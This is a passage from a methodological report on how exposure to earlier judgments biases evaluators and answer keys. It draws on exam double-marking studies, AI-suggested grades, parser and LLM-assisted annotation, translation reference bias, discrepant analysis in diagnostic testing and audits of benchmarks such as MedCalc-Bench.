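The small effect at ICML fits a wider pattern. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on live peer review and concluded that interventions often change what reviewers do but have little effect on their core judgments. Boudreau found larger effects when an experiment changed who did the reviewing or which information stood out. Putting other people's scores next to a reviewer's own changes which information stands out, so a project can't assume that its evaluators will change their scores as little as the ICML reviewers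 did.

### Second markers who can see the first mark

Exam boards sometimes have two people mark the same script. The second examiner may receive a clean copy or one showing the first examiner's marks and comments. Using the marked copy resembles the AI-first procedure, because the second examiner sees an earlier judgment before forming their own.

Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, compared re-marking with and without the first examiner's marks and comments visible. The study used 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked 100 clean scripts and 100 with the marks and comments still on them, so between them they covered every script in both forms. If the new mark differed from the original by more than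 10% of the marks available, the principal examiner made the final decision.

| Comparison with the first mark | First mark hidden | First mark visible |
|---|---|---|
| Greek: identical marks | 17% | 50% |
| Greek: average difference, out of 60 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Greek: sent to the principal examiner | 2.5% | 0% |
| English: identical marks | 3% | 36% |
| English: average difference, out of 40 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
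| English: sent to the principal examiner | 51.5% | 11.5% |

The first examiners' English marks averaged 22.1. The senior examiners awarded an average of 25.3 when they could not see those marks and 22.7 when they could. Seeing the first mark therefore removed about 80% of the gap between the two groups' averages, a much larger shift than is typical in experiments where people commit to an answer first. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason for caution about letting evaluators start from somebody else's score.

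Vidal Rodeiro offers two explanations for the closer agreement. The second examiners may have been unable to ignore the earlier marks, or the comments may have helped them see merits and faults they would otherwise have missed. These explanations have different implications for accuracy, but agreement with the first mark is not enough to tell them apart.

In either case, sighted marking led to fewer referrals. About a ninth of the English scripts went to the principal examiner under sighted marking, compared with about half under clean marking. This matters because many evaluation projects also ask an adjudicator to settle disagreements between two judges. If one judge has seen the other's verdict, most of those disagreements may disappear before they reach the adjudicator. Sighted marking also saved no time, since examiners marked five or six scripts an hour under both arrangements.

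Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) summarises several other comparisons by England's exam regulator and outside researchers. In 1979, Murphy found an average difference of 2.7 marks when senior examiners could see the first marks and 5.5 when they couldn't. In *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, Fearnley also compared annotated and clean scripts and found that double marking was slightly more reliable with clean ones.

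A 2012 study by Billington compared two ways exam boards supervise their assistant examiners. In one, senior examiners checked an assistant's work with the assistant's marks visible. In the other, assistants marked clean scripts for which the board already had a definitive mark. The first method appeared to overestimate the assistants' accuracy. This study is the closest parallel to evaluating a model, because an evaluator who sees the model's answer while grading it is in the same position as those senior examiners.

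### When seeing the first mark improves accuracy

Ofqual's experiment shows why exam boards might still prefer sighted marking. It involved 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exams, all from candidates who had asked for their marks to be checked. The examiners reviewed scripts with the original marks visible, and later marked clean copies. Pairs of examiners also compared the marks they had given independently, discussed any differences and agreed on a final mark. The researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging all the marks it received on clean copies.

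The agreed marks came closest to the estimated true scores: 28% matched exactly and 86% were within two marks, compared with 18% and 74% of the original marks. Sighted review came second, ahead of a single clean re-mark. A lone examiner starting afresh can misread an answer or overlook part of it, and has no earlier mark to check against. A sighted reviewer in effect combines two people's judgments, which tends to reduce error.

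Each clean mark was part of the average used to estimate the true score, which favoured clean marking. Sighted review still beat the single clean re-mark, so its advantage is probably real. The agreed marks were also favoured, because they started from two of the clean marks. They beat sighted review by only five or six percentage points, and some or all of that lead may come from how the true score was estimated.

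Marking a script after another examiner and agreeing a mark with a colleague both help give the candidate the right result. Neither is suitable for finding out how good the first examiner was, which is the kind of thing most model evaluations are meant to measure. But in the paired method, the examiners' separate marks remain on file. A project that kept such records could use the agreed mark as its best answer and compare the independent marks with it to measure each examiner's error.

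The researchers also modelled a rule that kept the original mark unless the reviewer's differed by more than two or three marks. They hoped this would stop reviewers from replacing one defensible mark with another, but it moved the results further from the estimated true scores, evidently because small corrections contained useful information. The WhoSaidIt project told an expert to leave a label alone unless the evidence against it was clear. That instruction may also have prevented useful corrections, although the project's labels were categories rather than points on a scale.

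Consequences for the candidate may also affect which way reviewers change marks. On one of the exams, reviewers in the experiment lowered 38% of the marks, while reviewers of the same scripts in the original appeals had lowered only 23%. Ofqual suggests that examiners may be reluctant to take marks away from a real candidate. The experiment also took place months later and on paper instead of on screen, which might explain the difference instead.

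### Grades suggested by an AI

Teachers who use AI to help with marking may see a suggested grade before giving their own. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports on a randomised experiment with 1,300 teachers, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested grade, labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. According to PsyPost, the suggested grade was always 5 out of 10. But a checklist of correct and incorrect parts showed that the work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other.

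When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were 22% more unfair, by the researchers' measure, if the label said that an AI had produced it. The checklist showed which parts were right, so the teachers could have worked out the correct grade. Trust in AI is therefore a weaker excuse for them than for the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment, who had just watched the supposed AI get ten cases right.

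All these teachers saw a wrong grade, so the 22% is the effect of the label alone. It excludes any influence a wrong grade has when it comes from a colleague. The finding supports source-blind evaluation, because hiding the label would at least remove the extra deference to an AI.

The researchers also asked teachers about the grader's ability and responsibility, to find out why they had deferred. They asked after the grading so that the questions could not affect the grades. But Silicon Canals points out that, with this order, teachers who had already accepted a suggested grade may have rated its source favourably to justify their decision. Similarly, the validators' verdicts on an item in Tampered ML may have reflected their own earlier choice.

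Two other registered experiments include teachers who see no AI grade. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* randomly assigns teachers to see no suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a brief explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) compares grading without AI to grading with an untrained or a trained AI. These comparisons can measure how far a suggestion moves teachers' grades. An experiment would also need a group of teachers who recorded their own grade before seeing the AI's to test whether committing first reduces that movement. Until someone runs one, the grant competition is better evidence about grades that a marker has already recorded.

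How much a teacher should adjust a grade after seeing an AI's depends on how good the AI's grades are, and they can be good. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 ways of using language models to grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. A teacher using that system would have good reason to take its grades seriously.

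The models' grading was also easy to disrupt. When the researchers added a short instruction to act as a strict grader, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) either made average errors of at least eight marks or stopped grading altogether. A teacher who sees only the suggested grade can't tell that such an instruction influenced it. A teacher who has already graded a batch of scripts independently will notice a consistent gap of eight marks, but one who starts from the AI's grades may just begin to mark more harshly.

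## How exposure enters reference answers and reference-based ratings

A teacher who accepts an AI's suggested grade affects one student's result, but when an annotator accepts a model's suggested label, it may go into an answer key that a project may then use to score the same model and many others.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 800 right. Annotators who would make no mistakes on their own review its labels. They keep the 800 correct ones, but they also accept a quarter of the 200 wrong ones. The finished key contains 50 errors, all of them the model's. Scored against this key, the model's accuracy is

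0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85%

More generally, if the model's true accuracy is *p* and annotators accept a share *a* of its errors, its measured accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*. A perfect model would score 95%, because it would disagree with the key on the 50 faulty items. The key halves the gap between the two models, from 20 points to 10.

On the 50 items where the key contains the first model's errors, other models gain a point by repeating the error and lose one by answering correctly. A second model that is also right on 800 items might, if it resembles the first, repeat 30 of the errors and get 10 of those items right, for a score of 82%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it should get about 40 right and repeat perhaps 2, for a score of about 76%. All three models would have the same true accuracy of 80%, but scoring against the key would rank them by their resemblance to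 the first.

Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the problem, though projects often treat it as a sign of a reliable key. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of items when they work alone, and never make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, they agree on 81% of items. Now both see labels from the model, which is right on 80% of items. They accept all the correct labels, and each independently accepts half of the wrong ones and corrects the rest. Each annotator is still right on 90% of items, but they now agree on 90%, partly because they sometimes accept the same error. The model's agreement with either annotator rises from 72% to 90%.

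### Answer keys made by correcting a parser

A parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and names the grammatical relation, such as subject or object. Researchers have often made answer keys for parsers by asking people to correct a parser's output. In a 1993 study by Marcus and colleagues that supported this method, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags.

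*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) was the first study to systematically measure how this method affects parsers' scores. It used 360 sentences by learners of English and five MIT students with months of annotation experience. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The researchers assigned these roles at random and didn't tell the students whether the annotation they were correcting came from a person or a program.

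This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words where each parser matched the key on both the link and the relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated from scratch by a person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human answer key, but each scored about four points higher than the other against the key made from its own output. Turbo's apparent error rate fell from 17.7% on the human key to 10.8% on its own, the drop we would see if the students had accepted 39% of its errors.

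Each parser also gained two or three points on the key made from the other's output. The researchers had trained both on the same annotated sentences, and the parsers' outputs matched each other on 87% of words, more than either matched the human key. A student who left one of Turbo's mistakes in place therefore often raised RBG's score as well.

Some of these gains could come from learning, if the parsers' output corrected slips that people make when they start from scratch. To check, the fifth student compared the keys wherever they differed, again without knowing their sources. Students in this role preferred the human key in 58% to 64% of disagreements about links and relations. When a student had approved a choice that only one parser had made, they preferred the human version about 80% of the time, so most of those approvals were probably mistakes.

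When both parsers had made the same choice, the judges' preference for the human version fell to 58% for links and 52% for relations. In many of these cases, two annotations may have been defensible and the student left the parsers' choice alone. A key can therefore favour a model without containing more errors, because seeing the model's answer leads annotators to choose it in close cases.

Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review only the annotations on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch. This would save time with little loss of quality, but much of the shared advantage would remain. The method is therefore better suited to producing training data than to comparing parsers with people.

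None of the students annotated a sentence themselves before correcting the parser's version. If they had locked in their own annotations first, those would have resembled the human key in the first row, and the inflation would have depended on how many they changed after seeing the parser's output.

### Suggestions for ambiguous labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment with 410 online workers on a more subjective task. In its main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw suggested labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

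The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's labels were identical in both calculations, so the whole increase came from the change in the key.

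With GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided workers. If a key moved towards GPT-4's labels, Llama's score would probably rise too, as happened with the two parsers.

The suggestions also made the speakers appear to rely on data more often. Unaided workers found only 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

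Unanimous agreement with the model also became more common. Without suggestions, all five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, this rose to 38%. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence and failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others, so a project would not have detected the influence from either measure.

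The score of 0.47 may be too low. Unaided workers agreed only moderately with one another, and some may have missed labels that GPT-4 was right to suggest. Without an independent standard, the experiment could not show how much of the rise came from learning.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern among specialists. Four policy experts assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one transcript alone and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. For each transcript, one expert worked alone and another had the suggestions.

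| GPT-4's topic assignments | Against unaided experts | Against experts who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the expert also made | 44% | 71% |
| Share of the expert's assignments that GPT-4 found | 58% | 80% |
| Agreement with the expert (kappa) | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Individual experts varied widely around this average. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 was 0.60 without suggestions and 0.62 with them, while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. These comparisons involve different transcripts, which may explain part of each difference. Experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, which is useful if the suggestions are good but may mean that the experts checked less.

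GPT-4 had influenced the categories even before this stage. Two experts had drawn up a list of topics with GPT-4's proposals in front of them and finished with 12, while the other two had worked without the proposals and finished with 27. All four then agreed on the final 20, which everyone used. The unaided labels were still assigned without seeing GPT-4's labels, but its proposals had influenced which labels were available, as GPT-4 had also influenced the guidelines in WhoSaidIt. Locking an initial answer doesn't prevent this kind of influence.

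Neither the online workers nor the experts had labelled a text themselves before they saw the suggestions for it.

### Students who corrected many suggestions

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 21 students labelled tweets as supporting, opposing or merely mentioning the government's pandemic measures, or as unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts, and seven saw suggestions from a version of that model retrained on the students' own labels.

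The students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't seem to become less critical as they got used to it. They corrected at least 288 of the 1,400 suggestions they saw. Many of the model's mistakes were easy to spot. For example, it treated a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government measures, apparently because the tweet contained the word "measures".

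On 60 tweets with an expert label, these students were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw no suggestions. They also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.78 against 0.48. But the researchers had used these 60 tweets to train the model, and its suggestions were right for 97% of them. A student who accepted every suggestion would have done even better, so the result shows that good suggestions help but is little evidence of how well students resist bad ones.

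The new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. To estimate inflation, a project needs to know the share of errors that annotators accept, and it can't calculate that from a count of corrections. The model had been right on 68% of tweets in earlier testing, which suggests that students who accepted about 72% of its suggestions weren't simply copying it. They could still have accepted a fair number of errors while rejecting some correct suggestions.

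Beck and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels. Models trained on the aided students' labels predicted the experts' labels better than models trained on the unaided students' labels. The aided students may have learned from the suggestions. But the suggestions came from a model trained on those experts' labels, so the students could simply have passed that model's labeling patterns on to the new models.

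These students hadn't committed to an answer first either, so commitment can't explain why they were more resistant. The task probably made a difference, because people find it easier to reject a plainly wrong suggestion than a debatable one. The students chose one of four fairly distinct categories, whereas the online workers and policy experts could apply several of 20 overlapping labels.

### What carries over to committed answers

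In all four studies, annotators started from the model's answer, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to what happens when people commit first. But if a project uses annotators' revised answers as its answer key, every error they adopt from the model still raises the model's score, and committing first only changes how often they adopt one.

The veterinary radiologists who committed first changed 5% of the findings on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. If annotators adopted 5% of a model's errors, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 81%. The doctors who read GPT-4's criticism of their diagnoses revised their answers much more often, so a model that argues for its answers could gain considerably more.

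Using the locked initial answers as the key would remove this gain, but the key would then contain the annotators' mistakes. Correcting those mistakes only where the model disagrees with the key introduces a different bias in the model's favour.

### Ratings that depend on the reference

A reference answer can also influence a rating, which is the reverse effect. Machine translation researchers have argued about this for years because they often want ratings from people who can't read the original language. These raters judge a translation by comparing it with a human one.

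Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of human reference translation affects ratings of machine translations. They used 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations, for which four professional teams had each produced references. Twenty translators and language researchers, five per reference, rated from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed.

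The same 100 translations received average scores of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74, depending on which reference raters saw. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 beside a reference that ended "beyond your control", but between 2.0 and 2.8 beside freer translations. Raters also agreed slightly more when they used the same reference (kappa 0.20) than when they used different ones (0.16). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters, and recommended comparing translations with the original text instead.

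Ma, Graham and colleagues disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017). They found that the first study had miscalculated its confidence intervals, making them too narrow. The corrected intervals for the two kappas overlapped, so the difference in agreement could be due to chance.

They also pointed out that raters who used the same reference differed widely. In one group of five, individual averages spanned 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages. The references might therefore have had nothing to do with the gap between groups.

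That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the average of five people's scores varies less than one person's score. Judging by the spread within the groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of four group averages. It would produce a gap of 0.76 in perhaps one case in a hundred. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the averages are still evidence that the reference mattered. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, because Fomicheva and Specia deliberately chose sentences whose references varied greatly in their similarity to the machine translation.

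Ma and colleagues then ran a new test in which professional translators corrected each machine translation while looking at the original text. Online workers rated the uncorrected translation twice, once beside an ordinary reference and once beside its corrected version. The corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where the machine translation is wrong. If ordinary references made raters penalise good but unusual wording, some translations would score well beside the corrected version and badly beside the ordinary reference.

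Very few did. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.89 for the 100 Chinese–English translations and 0.85 for the 70 from English into Spanish. BLEU, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, did much worse, at 0.40 and 0.59. People are evidently far better than BLEU at recognising different wordings of the same meaning.

| | Fomicheva and Specia | Ma and colleagues |
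|---|---|---|
| What changed between ratings | Which of four human references people saw | Whether people saw an ordinary reference or a corrected version of the translation |
| Ratings per translation | Five for each reference | At least 15 for each version |
| What the design detects best | Scores that are higher or lower overall | Changes in which translations score well |
| Main weakness | Groups of raters may differ in strictness | A correction may leave some of the machine's errors in place |

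The two findings are compatible. A correlation doesn't change if a reference lowers every score by the same amount, so the second study couldn't detect the kind of difference in average scores that the first found. Together, the findings suggest that a reference can make raters stricter or more lenient without greatly changing how they rank translations. This shift matters more when deciding whether a system has reached a fixed standard than when comparing two systems against the same reference.

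The corrected translations also raise the problem that Berzak and colleagues measured. A translator who edits machine output may leave an error or an awkward phrase in place, and a rater who compares the output with the edited version won't see a difference there. This makes the edited version a less neutral reference than it appears, though this alone seems unlikely to have produced such high correlations.

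Two translations did score much worse beside the ordinary reference. In one case, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine had translated "A straightforward man" with a Spanish word meaning "simple", while the reference used one meaning "sincere". Ma and colleagues considered both words accurate. They reasonably treated two cases out of 170 as too few to show a general bias, but in both, the reference led raters to undervalue a correct answer.

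### References in current translation evaluation

Mistakes in references matter more now that machine translations are often better than the references. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected results from WMT, a conference that compares translation systems each year and has had human translations rated alongside the machine ones. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the year and language pair, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that machine translations now beat the human reference on measures of accuracy.

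A rater who trusts a reference of this quality may mark down a better translation for differing from it. Automatic scores can also be biased, even when the reference is correct. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) notes that human translators tend to carry features of the original language into their translations, so automatic scores favour systems with the same style.

Some references also come from machines. WMT told translators not to use machine translation for its 2020 references, but one agency used it anyway. *Detecting Post-Edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, by Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, describes two ways to detect this. One is to check whether the suspected source system scores unusually well compared with another good system. The other is to check whether it scores much better against the suspect reference than against other references.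 Both checks pointed to the Czech reference, and a manual search found traces of editing in particular sentences. The first check would also have exposed the parser-based answer keys, on which two equally good parsers scored about four points apart.

A reference answer made by correcting an old model's output can also penalise a newer model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,220 English–Hindi segments at Amazon in which people had corrected an older system's translations. The corrected translation was closer to the older system's output in 55% of segments and closer to a newer model's in 24%. Editors had an obvious reason to keep wording that was already acceptable, though the older system might have been closer to human style anyway.

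The researchers then trained the newer model in several ways and used the corrected translations as references. The version that improved most on a set of quality checks had the worst BLEU score. Another version, trained to imitate the corrected translations, gained 8.4 BLEU points, but the share of segments that passed all the quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. A language model carried out most of these checks, but professional translators reviewed 2,000 segments from the first version and confirmed its improvement. The first version's BLEU score was low partly because it used everyday Hindi terms, as the company's style guide required, while the references used more formal ones.

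WMT now depends less on references for its main results. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), people usually rated 18 systems per language pair by marking errors in the translations, and the automatic ranking was used only to place the remaining systems. For its main 2026 task, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obvious outliers by comparing translations. This avoids treating one human translation as correct, though seeing a strong rival translation beside the one being judged could influence a rater in a similar way.

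WMT (2026) made references optional in a separate task, in which automatic methods predict those human ratings. It warned that any references it supplied would be machine translations, either edited by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. In 2020, the rules had prohibited editing machine output. Disclosing this at least lets researchers check whether a reference favours the system it came from, and the final standard is a human rating rather than similarity to the reference.

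### The evaluator's initial answer as a private reference

In a commit-then-compare protocol, evaluators can use their own answer as a reference even if nobody gives them one. This may make them stricter with an answer from the model that takes a different approach, as the freer references seemed to make raters stricter with the machine translations.

A private reference has some advantages over a shared one. Evaluators who have worked through a problem know why their answer takes the form it does, which should help them recognise an equivalent one. Their answers also differ, so some of the bias those answers introduce should average out when several people rate the same item. A shared reference can push all the ratings in the same direction, as may have happened in the study by Aledhari and colleagues. Language models used as judges can also rely too heavily on a supplied reference.

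When only one evaluator rates each item, that person's errors can't be averaged out against other ratings, so translation researchers' advice to go back to the original text is useful. An evaluator who marks an answer down should be able to find a fault in it by checking it against the question and the evidence, not just by noticing that it differs from their own. The raters who saw only the Spanish word for "sincere" had good reason to mark "simple" as wrong, but if they had also been shown the English phrase, they could have seen that both words were possible.

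## Why reviewing only the disagreements favours the model

When a project uses evaluators' locked answers as its key, the way to look for mistakes in them that takes the least work is one-sided review, which means rechecking only the items where the model gave a different answer. The senior expert in the WhoSaidIt project did this with selected disagreements. But when the model's answer and the key are wrong in the same way, nobody rechecks the item, and the model's answer is counted as correct. The model's score therefore comes out too high even if the reviewer is unbiased and never makes an error.

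### The arithmetic

Suppose every question has two options, the model is right with probability *a* = 0.8, the key is right with probability *h* = 0.9, and their errors are independent. The items then divide as follows.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | ah = 72% | a(1 − h) = 8% |
| Model wrong | (1 − a)h = 18% | (1 − a)(1 − h) = 2% |

With only two options, a model and a key that are both wrong must have given the same answer. They therefore agree on 74% of items, and the reviewer sees the other 26%. Let *s* be the probability that the reviewer sides with the model when it is right, and *e* the probability when it is wrong. The model's measured accuracy after the review is

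ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) + a(1 − h)s + (1 − a)he

| Reviewer | s | e | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the key | 0 | 0 | 74% |
| Never makes a mistake | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| Is right 90% of the time, whoever is wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Accepts more of the model's errors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 84.8% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87% |

The model's true accuracy is 80%. The perfect reviewer overestimates it by two points because errors shared by the model and the evaluator count as agreements and are never reviewed. The coin does worse than any of the human reviewers because a review can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse.

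The fourth reviewer's score is 4.8 points too high. How much of that comes from exposure depends on how the same person would have judged the disputed items without seeing the model's answer. Suppose they would have judged them as the third reviewer did. Selection then accounts for 2 points, ordinary mistakes for 1, and exposure for the remaining 1.8. A project could measure the effect of exposure by randomly hiding the model's answer from some reviewers. That would not reveal the selection effect, because both groups would still review only disputed items.

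The third reviewer's ordinary mistakes help the model here because it is wrong in most of the disputes. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would be right in most disputes, and those mistakes would lower its score slightly.

One-sided review can also distort comparisons between models. After a perfect review, the key is wrong on only 2% of items, down from 10%, but all of its remaining errors match the first model's. A second model with the same true accuracy and unrelated errors would score 78.8% against this key, 3.2 points behind the first.

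### Shared mistakes and extra options

For any number of answer options, with a perfect reviewer, the model's measured accuracy equals its true accuracy plus the share of items on which it and the key have the same wrong answer. That share is small if the model's errors are independent of the key's, but a misleading question can easily lead a person and a model to the same wrong answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on half of the items the key gets wrong, the shared errors rise to 5% of the test and the measured accuracy to 85%. If it does so on all of them, the model scores 90% and the reviewer corrects none of the key's errors, even though the key is wrong on a tenth of the items.

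With four options, two wrong answers can differ. If the model's and the key's wrong answers are each random among the three wrong options, they match on only 0.7% of items, and perfect review gives 80.7%. In practice, most people who answer incorrectly may choose the same tempting option, which brings the figure back towards 82%.

Extra options protect less against a reviewer who accepts wrong answers. The fourth reviewer would still give the model 83.7%, assuming they accept its wrong answers just as often when the key is also wrong.

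### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s. A new test for an infection may detect cases that the established test misses, so the established test is a flawed standard for judging the new one. Many researchers ran a further test on the samples where the two disagreed and corrected the established test's results accordingly. This practice is called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

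Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, criticised the use of this method to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The method exaggerates a test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears). Hadgu pointed out that this bias remains even when the further test is perfect.

The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example of how large the effect can be. A new test gives the right result for 212 of 220 people (96.4%) and agrees with an imperfect established test for 211 (95.9%). The two tests disagree about nine people, and a perfect third test shows that the new one was right about eight of them. Correcting the established test's results for those eight raises the agreement to 219 people (99.5%). The 219 include seven people for whom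 both tests were wrong.

The effect on sensitivity is larger. The new test misses 7 of the 51 people who have the condition, and the established test misses 6 of the same 7. After the correction, the new test appears to have missed 1 person out of 46, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is 86%. The two tests' errors are strongly correlated in this example. If the errors had been independent, the tests would have shared fewer than one on average.

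Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that the uncorrected comparison is biased too. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) examined the chlamydia tests, with cell culture as the established method, and concluded that discrepant analysis introduced a small bias in specificity, generally less than the bias from relying on culture alone. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate, however, depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

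Reviewing only the disagreements can make the score more or less accurate. In the worked case it helps, because the uncorrected score is 6 points too low and perfect review leaves it 2 points too high. In the FDA's example it hurts, because the uncorrected figure is half a point too low and the corrected one is 3 points too high. With a perfect reviewer, one-sided review brings the score closer to the truth only when the items that the model alone gets right outnumber the shared errors by more than two to one. The model alone is right on 8% of items in the worked case, against 2% shared errors, and on eight people in the FDA's example, against seven. A project that never examines its agreements can't tell whether the review improves its score.

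*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* provides a real example. For one of the two bacteria it detects, the assay had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96% compared with an existing laboratory test. The two tests disagreed about three specimens. After using a third method to resolve the disagreements, the researchers reported 100% for both measures. The revised figures are also doubtful because the assay's own positive results rose from 12 to 14 between the two tables, which correcting the reference could not have caused.

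Even repeating one of the original tests can raise agreement. In *Inter-platform agreement and diagnostic performance of the automated LIAISON® chemiluminescence immunoassay*, two tests for a pneumonia bacterium disagreed about 47 of 318 patients. Repeating one of them for those 47 removed 16 of the disagreements, which raised agreement from 85% to 90%. Some of the change may reflect a real improvement, because the repeat used the same thawed sample as the other test. But if the repeated test is inconsistent, repeating it would also have changed some results for patients on whom the two tests had agreed, and the researchers didn't repeat it for those patients.

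The further test should also make different mistakes from the new one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* discusses studies of a gut-infection test based on PCR, a technique for copying DNA. Researchers had used other PCR methods to settle disagreements between this test and the standard methods, and one would expect those PCR methods to agree with the new test. They generally did when only the new test had found an infection, but they more often agreed with the standard methods when only the new test had missed one.

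Researchers can investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what further testing found but bases the panel's performance figures on the original results. The FDA recommends this approach. Errors in the established test still affect the figures, but readers can at least see what the figures mean.

### Which items did recent benchmark audits review?

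MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 extracted the facts behind its answer key, and scripts turned them into scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, rechecked the key in two stages:

- Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated the answers to all 1,047 test questions without seeing the old ones. They agreed sufficiently on 887 questions, and the result conflicted with the old key on 286 of those.
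- Physicians recalculated 50 of the 286, in most cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer 37 times and with the old one 10 times.

The first stage covered every question, whether or not a model under test had disagreed with the key. The second stage was one-sided, because the physicians saw none of the 601 questions on which Gemini had confirmed the old key. Its results are good evidence that the new answer is usually better when it conflicts with the old one, but if GPT-4 and Gemini had misread a note in the same way, nobody would have noticed the error.

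This also limits the estimates for the whole test. Ye and colleagues say that at least 27% of the old answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate, which counts all 286 conflicts as faults in the old key. But the physicians agreed with the old answer in a fifth of the conflicts they checked, so the true figure could be lower than 27%. It could also be higher if the old and new answers share undetected errors. In another calculation, Ye and colleagues treat the old and new answers as within 5% of each other on all 761 questions without a flagged conflict. This is true of only 601 of them, because the other 160 have no agreed new answer.

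Ye and colleagues calculate that the old key understated the accuracy of current models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Much of that difference is probably real, given the physicians' results. But most of the new key consists of Gemini's answers, so a model that makes the same mistakes will receive some undeserved credit.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested a system that looks for factual errors in chatbots' medical answers. Human annotators and GPT-5, acting as an automated judge, each checked the answers section by section. Medical experts and fact-checkers then separately adjudicated 834 sections. In 95% of these, the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The experts and fact-checkers did not examine about 900 other sections, nearly all of which the annotators and GPT-5 had passed as correct.

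GPT-5's precision, the share of its flags that were justified, was 2% on the sections where the annotators were unanimous and 90% after either kind of adjudication. It rose because the annotators had missed many errors. One-sided selection doesn't explain the rise, because the adjudicators examined almost every section that GPT-5 had flagged.

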